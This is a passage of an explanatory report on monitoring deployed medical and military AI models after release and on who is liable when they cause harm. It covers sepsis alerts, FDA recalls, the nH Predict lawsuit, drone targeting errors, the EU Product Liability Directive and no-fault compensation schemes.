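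The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after receiving its first Covid-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later examined how Epic's sepsis model had behaved at Michigan and three other health systems.

| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
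|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients stayed at home. If that had been the only change, the same 953 alerts among fewer patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise probably came from sicker patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so these figures cannot show whether the extra alerts were false. They point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis and these patients had a virus.

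The pause also had a drawback, because in the earlier Michigan study the model had flagged about 17 septic patients a month who had not received timely antibiotics. A narrower response, such as silencing alerts only on Covid-19 wards, might have kept some of that benefit, but it would have been hard to organise during an emergency.

Nurses noticed the problem at Michigan, and the hospital could act on their reports. It already had a Clinical Intelligence Committee, headed by Karandeep Singh, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend such a committee, with members who understand both the system and its clinical use. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, urges buyers to decide in advance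 how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

The person with that authority needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and a replacement for the model, such as the NEWS points system. Staff must hear immediately that the alerts are off. Otherwise, a nurse who has relied on them for two years may assume that no alert means her patients are well.

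### Recalls and incident reports

Outsiders can see little of this work. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools. The review relied on documents the FDA publishes when it authorises a device, so some manufacturers may have plans that those documents leave out.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, as well as a removal from the market. There were 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors, though one fault could count several times if it affected several devices. Of the 182 events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the figure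 for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and specialty.

A later study also links recalls to missing clinical evidence, but less firmly. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. Once they adjusted for other features, the extra risk became uncertain. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with a learned model. For 22 of the 43, there was no matching incident report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice in Europe, so hospitals would have found no warning in these public databases.

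*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI devices were recalled and 5.2% had a reported adverse event, both lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. These rates could mean that the devices are safer, or that people seldom recognise and report their failures.

The reports favour the second explanation. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether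 the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall. Only two reports concerned deaths, and the device was apparently not to blame in either case.

The form has three categories: malfunction, injury and death. Drift fits none of them well. A model with 80% sensitivity will miss 20 of every 100 cases even when it is working as designed, so one missed case is not evidence of a malfunction. Only a rate can show that the model's performance has declined, and a rate can't be calculated from the database because it doesn't record how often the device is used.

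Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists 244 authorised stand-alone AI products with no adverse event reports or recalls, including software that looks for cancers and fractures. The consultancy argues convincingly that they cannot all be free of serious errors. It also found that the makers of some products with many reports had reviewed their products' performance and reported small problems. A hospital that chose the product with the fewest reports might therefore choose the maker that checks its product least thoroughly. In August, ECRI (2026) opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors, which gives hospitals another way to report them, but this too depends on someone noticing the error.

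### The FDA's request and the replies

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. The request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World (2025)*, acknowledges that tests on past data cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked which measures people use, where they get outcome data, what prompts them to investigate further, how they respond when performance declines, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no duties.

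Manufacturers replied that existing controls are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the company Olympus. They point out that quality system rules already require every device maker to handle complaints, gather feedback and correct faulty products. They argue that a separate framework for AI would add a burden without improving safety. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, also favours existing tools, but it includes among them mandatory post-approval studies for high-risk devices. Such studies would cover few AI devices, because nearly all of them reach the market through 510(k) clearance.

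The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to change its incident reports so that they can record problems specific to AI, such as bias and drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests with known error rates to replace checks that are now often manual and sporadic.

One set of duties with a clear owner is better than two overlapping sets, as the manufacturers argue. But complaints depend on users noticing something wrong, and a missed case of sepsis often looks like a patient who simply became ill. The manufacturer also seldom learns what happened to the patient, because the hospital holds that record. Existing rules could work if the FDA made clear that those rules include a duty to measure error rates, and if contracts required hospitals to share outcomes and developers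 to return the pooled results.

The FDA has not issued a monitoring rule since. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which again asked about monitoring after approval (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most practical step came on 3 December, when ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards.

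Small hospitals need this kind of pooling, run by a body that sells none of the models. The results are unlikely to appear before 2028 if ECRI collects the 12 months of data after recruitment ends. The contract concerns medical devices, so a hospital using an exempt sepsis alert should not rely on it.

### Weapons in service

No armed force is known to publish error rates for a learned targeting model in use. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to confirm, before certain weapons reach troops, that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's data and use. This requirement does not cover weapons exempt from senior review or software that only recommends targets.

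True outcomes are much harder to collect in war than in a hospital. A drone that destroys its target often destroys itself and the evidence, and the enemy may hold the ground. Suppose analysts can identify the target afterwards in 80 of 200 attacks, and find that 4 were wrong, or 5%. The other 120 attacks took place mostly at night or in fog, when the model also performs worse. If 15% of those were wrong, the true total is 22 errors in 200 attacks, or 11%. Missed targets are even harder to count, because nobody records a tank that a drone flew past.

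An armed force could reduce both problems by storing the video that its drones transmit and having analysts label a random sample without seeing the model's output. Even then, an adaptive enemy shortens the time available to check each version of the model. If analysts confirm 20 cases a week and the developer retrains the model every two weeks, each version yields only 40 cases. That is enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to about 63%, but not a much smaller fall.

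Names marked by Israel's Lavender model were reportedly checked by hand once, about two weeks into the war. That check could not measure the error rate at the lower thresholds that officers reportedly used on some days, and officers who had stopped examining the underlying intelligence were unlikely to discover it.

Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them, unlike the exercise results for Patriot, which went unheeded. The Senate committee's proposed central store of failure reports would help testers find patterns that no single unit can see. The Pentagon's operational testing office is an obvious choice to study these reports, but it now has fewer staff to do so.

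A military can justify keeping the details of a fault secret, because an enemy could exploit them. It has much less reason to withhold how many attacks it reviewed or how many it found to be mistaken. Without those totals, the public cannot tell whether a weapon rarely fails or whether nobody is counting its failures. Congressional committees and inspectors with security clearance could check the details that stay secret.

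Under the June 2026 White House memorandum, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a military model may be unable to turn the model off itself, a problem that hospitals don't have. The developer needs a named officer it can call at any hour, who can reach every unit using that version. That officer will also have to weigh what the troops lose without the model. Suspending an air defence system after it shoots down a friendly aircraft may leave a base open to the next missile, so the order should specify what will protect the base in the meantime.

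## Who pays or is punished when a model causes harm

When a model misses a patient's sepsis, or a drone destroys a tractor, the victim's family may want compensation, punishment or both. Civil law can make a hospital or company pay, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Criminal law punishes individuals and usually depends on what they intended or knew. An invented case from each field shows which failures can lead to compensation or punishment.

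### A missed case of sepsis

A 30-year-old woman with an infection spends the night in a small American hospital. Her pulse rises and she becomes confused. The sepsis model gives her a score of 22, below the alert threshold of 25. Seeing no alert, the doctor waits until morning, and the patient dies. At this threshold the model detects only 35% of septic patients her age, as Epic's newer model did in the Boston test. The developer had told customers only the average detection rate for all ages, and the hospital had never tested the model on its own patients.

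| Defendant | What the family has to prove | Where the fault lay | Records that would help decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have treated her without an alert | Use of the output | Nurses' notes, with times |
| Hospital | It was careless in choosing, testing or maintaining the model | Threshold, local validation, monitoring | Test results by age, the signed threshold decision, reviews of missed cases |
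| Developer | The model was defective, or the warnings were inadequate | Training data, reported performance | The developer's own results by age, and what it told customers |

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists unclear accountability among four critical gaps in how American hospitals govern AI. A harmed patient's family can at least start from familiar kinds of legal claim.

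A doctor commits malpractice when they harm a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would give. That standard does not yet generally require doctors to follow a model's recommendations. A doctor is therefore more likely to be held liable for giving unusual treatment because of a wrong recommendation than for ignoring a correct one and giving ordinary care. In this case the missing alert is a poor defence, because a competent doctor would probably have acted on confusion and a fast pulse in a patient with an infection. But if the family sues only the doctor, the doctor may end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, while the people who chose and tested the model do not have to explain their decisions.

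A hospital must usually pay for the negligence of staff it employs. In many states it also has its own duty to take reasonable care over equipment. The hospital might argue that many others don't test their models locally either. A court can treat that common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it can also find that the whole industry has been careless. The Joint Commission's guidance on AI could help the family, even though it is voluntary.

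Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Suppose 30% of patients like her die when treatment starts in the morning, and 15% when it starts at night. Of every 30 who die after late treatment, 15 would have lived with earlier treatment. The probability that the delay killed her is exactly 50%, and American civil courts normally require more than that. (Some states allow compensation for the lost chance of survival itself.)

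To win against the hospital, the family must also show that a more careful choice of threshold would have produced an alert. Suppose a threshold of 20 would have detected 60% of septic patients her age instead of 35%. It would then have caught 25 of every 65 patients missed at the higher threshold, or 38%. If the hospital stored every score, the family can show that her score of 22 would have set off the alert, but if it stored only alerts, their best evidence is the 38% chance that the lower threshold would have caught her case.

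The family could sue the developer under product liability law, which in many states does not always require proof of carelessness. They would still have to show that a product was defective, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. If it is not, the family has to prove negligence. Federal approval can also block a claim. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval bars most state-law claims about a device's design, but it had ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not. Nearly all AI devices have only 510(k) clearance, so most developers cannot rely on this defence.

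The licence between the hospital and the developer may then determine who pays. Suppose a jury awards the family $2 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. If an enforceable clause requires the hospital to reimburse the developer for patients' claims, the hospital pays the full $2 million. The clause also weakens the developer's financial reason to test the model separately by age group. A hospital should refuse to cover faults in the training data, the updates or the developer's performance figures, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

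### The European Union's new rules

In the European Union, the family of someone killed by a defective model could soon have a stronger claim against its developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that go on the market or into use from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death or injury caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union, which explain the directive's purpose, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

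| Rule | Effect in the sepsis case |
|---|---|
| A court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so | The missing alert counts towards a finding of defect, as a silent smoke alarm would |
| The manufacturer stays liable for software updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety | The developer cannot escape by showing that the model was sound when sold |
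| A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible | The family can ask for test results by age |
| A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires | Missing records count against the developer |
| A warning does not make a defective product safe | A line in the manual about young patients is not enough |
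| Someone else's error does not reduce what the manufacturer owes | The doctor's delay does not shrink the family's claim against the developer |
| No contract can limit liability to the injured person | The hospital's licence cannot reduce the family's claim |

The family still has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The court will then presume the defect or the link unless the developer proves otherwise.

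One missed case does not prove a defect, because the test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a warning system to catch everything. The family's best argument would be the low detection rate for patients her age. The directive does not set a minimum rate, so judges will have to decide what rate is low enough to make the system defective.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This is close to the distinction between an unforeseeable failure and one that nobody tested for. A developer that didn't check results by age could hardly use this defence, because any competent tester could have checked them. The directive lets countries remove the defence in some circumstances.

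The directive also treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control, which could include retraining it without the developer's consent. A hospital that only sets a bad threshold or ignores drift is not a manufacturer, so patients must rely on national negligence or contract law. The directive does not cover discrimination alone. A patient who lost a place in a care programme because of a model like Optum's would have no claim under the directive unless her health suffered as a result.

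National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law, and many are likely to miss the deadline of 9 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025. It also reports that a business group wants guidance on the presumptions because it fears countries will interpret them differently. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that Croatia and Lithuania had passed laws and that bills were before the German, Slovak and Dutch parliaments. France, Ireland, Austria and four other countries had not published drafts. Until a country acts, a patient there normally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The 1985 directive still covers products marketed before the deadline, though a substantial update afterwards may bring an old model under the new rules.

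The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, including claims against organisations that use AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a socialist member, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

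Kokalari's answer does not help the family in Munich much, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation and its high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply yet. A revived directive would be most useful for claims against hospitals, where patients still have to prove fault.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Insurers use decision models too. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, which forecasts how many days of care a patient needs after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, sets out the allegations in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken, aged 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care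 until he died.

Internal documents reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this is accurate, the use of the forecast is more at fault than the forecast itself. The lengths of earlier patients' stays do not establish how much care a particular patient needs, and staff under such a target have little freedom to disagree with the forecast.

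UnitedHealth denies that the model decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The "90% error rate" often quoted in this case is weaker evidence than it sounds. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 people were refused care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Those 180 reversals are a poor guide to the 99,800 refusals that weren't appealed, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter notes that patients won more than 80% of appeals against refusals of advance approval across private Medicare plans in 2023, so a high reversal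 rate is not unique to nH Predict.

Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Their claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota determined which records the company must hand over (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

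| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how the model works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code |
| Names of the people who designed, approved and implemented it | The data and rules behind it |
| Records of the company's AI Review Board about the model, and the members' names | The medical guidelines behind it |
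| Performance, pay and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other staff |
| Projected savings on care after hospital | General figures for revenue and profit |

The court also ordered the company to produce documents about government investigations. The court cited a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the model. Company policy, the model or both could have caused that increase, and the staff incentives and design goals may help show which.

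The contract claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its customers, so they do not directly test the model's label or validation. The plaintiffs could win even if nobody establishes whether the forecasts were accurate, and UnitedHealth could win even if the model is poor, provided it shows that physicians really made the decisions.

No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients and called for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. The court's *Scheduling Order*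 (2026) allowed this on 1 September, gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and required both sides to propose other new deadlines, so the dates set in May may have moved.

### A drone that attacks a tractor

Suppose the US Army's tank-recognising drone destroys a tractor abroad, killing a farmer and his two children. Nobody intended to attack them.

| Cause | Who was at fault | Can the law reach them? | Deciding record |
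|---|---|---|---|
| The training images contained no tractors | Contractor | Possibly, through a civil claim | Specifications, and what the contractor told the Army |
| Testers used the drone only in desert | Test organisation | Rarely | Test plan and report |
| Nobody acted on reports of earlier attacks on tractors | Officer who received the reports | Possibly, for neglect of duty | Incident reports, with the names of recipients |
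| The commander ignored a ban on using it over farmland | Commander | Yes under military law, but a war crime is harder to prove | Legal review, mission order, log of the drone's settings |

*State responsibility* is the broadest route. Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and owes reparation if they break the law of war, even if no individual is found guilty. For example, if American forces failed to take feasible precautions in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, the United States would be responsible whether the fault was in the software, the database or an officer's check.

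The state owes compensation only if it broke the law. If the Army took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, the farmer's death may have been lawful, and the United States may owe nothing. His relatives also usually need their own government to pursue the claim, because American law preserves the US government's immunity from suits over combat in wartime. The Army might offer them a payment, but they cannot demand one.

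Criminal responsibility needs more. A commander who deliberately orders an attack on civilians is guilty of a war crime. A commander can also be guilty of failing to control his troops, which lawyers call *command responsibility*. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, this requires that forces under his effective control committed a crime, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it punished. (The United States has not joined the court, but command responsibility is also part of the wider law of war.)

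The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone because a drone cannot commit a crime. If no soldier meant to hit civilians, there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could answer. The "should have known" standard covers crimes by the commander's troops, not every error rate the commander should have asked about.

The commander's knowledge of the model matters more when a prosecutor examines his own order. In the valley with 20 tanks and 60 tractors, he could expect the drones to attack 18 tanks and three tractors. Even if he knew those figures, the order would be a war crime on this ground only if he also knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking 18 tanks would bring a large advantage. If the valley held one tank instead of 20, he could expect the drones to attack 0.9 tanks and three tractors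 on average, and the prosecutor would have a much stronger case.

A commander who never asks for a model's error rate may be harder to convict of a war crime than one who reads it. American military law partly corrects this, because it can punish an officer for negligently failing to perform a duty. It is therefore important that a written order require commanders to learn the error rate.

Testers and engineers are even harder to prosecute. Most finish their work long before the attack, and a court would usually need proof that they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. An engineer who forgot to account for tractors did not knowingly help. An engineer who faked the test results could be charged with fraud or making false statements, but those charges would not cover the deaths.

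### The contractor's defence

American soldiers generally cannot sue their government for injuries in military service, so they or their families often sue the company that made the equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the helicopter's maker after his son drowned in a training crash. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward.

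The US Supreme Court has held that federal law can protect a contractor from such claims if three conditions are met. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026) restates those conditions.

| Condition | When the drone's maker could meet it | When it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | Officials reviewed and approved the training images and threshold | The contract only required the drone to recognise 90% of tanks |
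| The equipment conformed to them | The drone ran the approved version | The company had retrained the model without approval |
| The supplier warned the government of the dangers | The company reported that the model mistook 5% of tractors for tanks | The company knew this and kept quiet |

The defence generally does not cover a stock product or a defect that the specifications do not address. In the Court's example, the government specifies only how much cooling an air conditioner must provide, so the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A contract that specifies a detection rate but lets the company choose the training data looks similar.

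The June 2026 White House memorandum could strengthen the contractor's position, because it requires government approval for material changes to AI systems that troops depend on. An official who studies new training data before approving it takes over part of the decision. The company should not get the same protection if the official signs without reading the test results, so the approval record should show what the official saw.

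The condition about warnings requires a company to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so a company that never tests the drone on tractors has nothing to disclose. The Army can prevent this by specifying the tests in the contract and demanding all the results.

*Hencely* concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a man who worked there under a contract held by Fluor. The attack killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted the bomber. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required, but a lower court blocked Hencely's suit against Fluor because the suit arose from combat activities under military command.

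The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in April 2026. The government's immunity for combat does not by itself extend to contractors, and *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the exact conduct the suit challenges. The Court did not decide whether Fluor must pay. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) concludes that plaintiffs may now proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted.

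The dissenting judges warned that such cases could require classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders, according to the law firm Freshfields. This is a difficulty for a targeting model, because an enemy could exploit its error rates. But giving every contractor immunity would protect even one that had ignored the Army's instructions. The farmer's relatives would also face the cost of suing from abroad and arguments over which country's law applies.

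### Paying without proof of fault

Several proposals would compensate victims without requiring them to show that someone was guilty or careless. One is strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. Supporters argue that the company profits from the model, can spread the cost over its customers and is best able to make the model safer. The new EU directive comes close to strict liability but still requires a defect.

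Making developers liable for every case a warning system misses would be a mistake. Suppose a hospital has 75 cases of sepsis a year and the model detects 60 of them. If the developer owed $200,000 for each of the 15 it missed, it would pay $3 million a year, with no reduction for the 60 it detected. It would raise its price or stop selling the model, and the hospital could lose all 60 correct warnings. Liability makes more sense when the model performs below a stated level, provided someone other than the developer can check whether it meets that level.

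A no-fault fund would spread the cost more widely. The United States already taxes each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people injured by them, and the EU directive lets countries use or create compensation schemes for victims who can hold nobody liable. If models scored 10 million patients a year and 100 of them each received $300,000 for their injuries, the levy would be $3 a patient, plus administrative costs.

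Such a fund could pay families quickly, but it would still have to decide which deaths the model caused, since some patients die of sepsis even with an early warning. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, so the fund could instead charge more for models with worse results. It could also publish what it learns from claims.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a "war torts" regime, in which states would owe compensation for certain harms to civilians even if nobody had committed a war crime. A victim's relatives would not have to prove what a commander intended. The regime would also give armies a financial reason to reduce their weapons' errors.

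One objection to making states pay for harm is that a rich state might treat civilian deaths as a cost it can afford. Another is that states that use these weapons have little reason to agree to pay. Large-scale payment has a precedent in the United Nations commission that paid out about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council took the money from Iraq's oil revenue. A victorious army would have to agree to pay, and to open its strike records so that a claims body could establish whose drone caused the harm.
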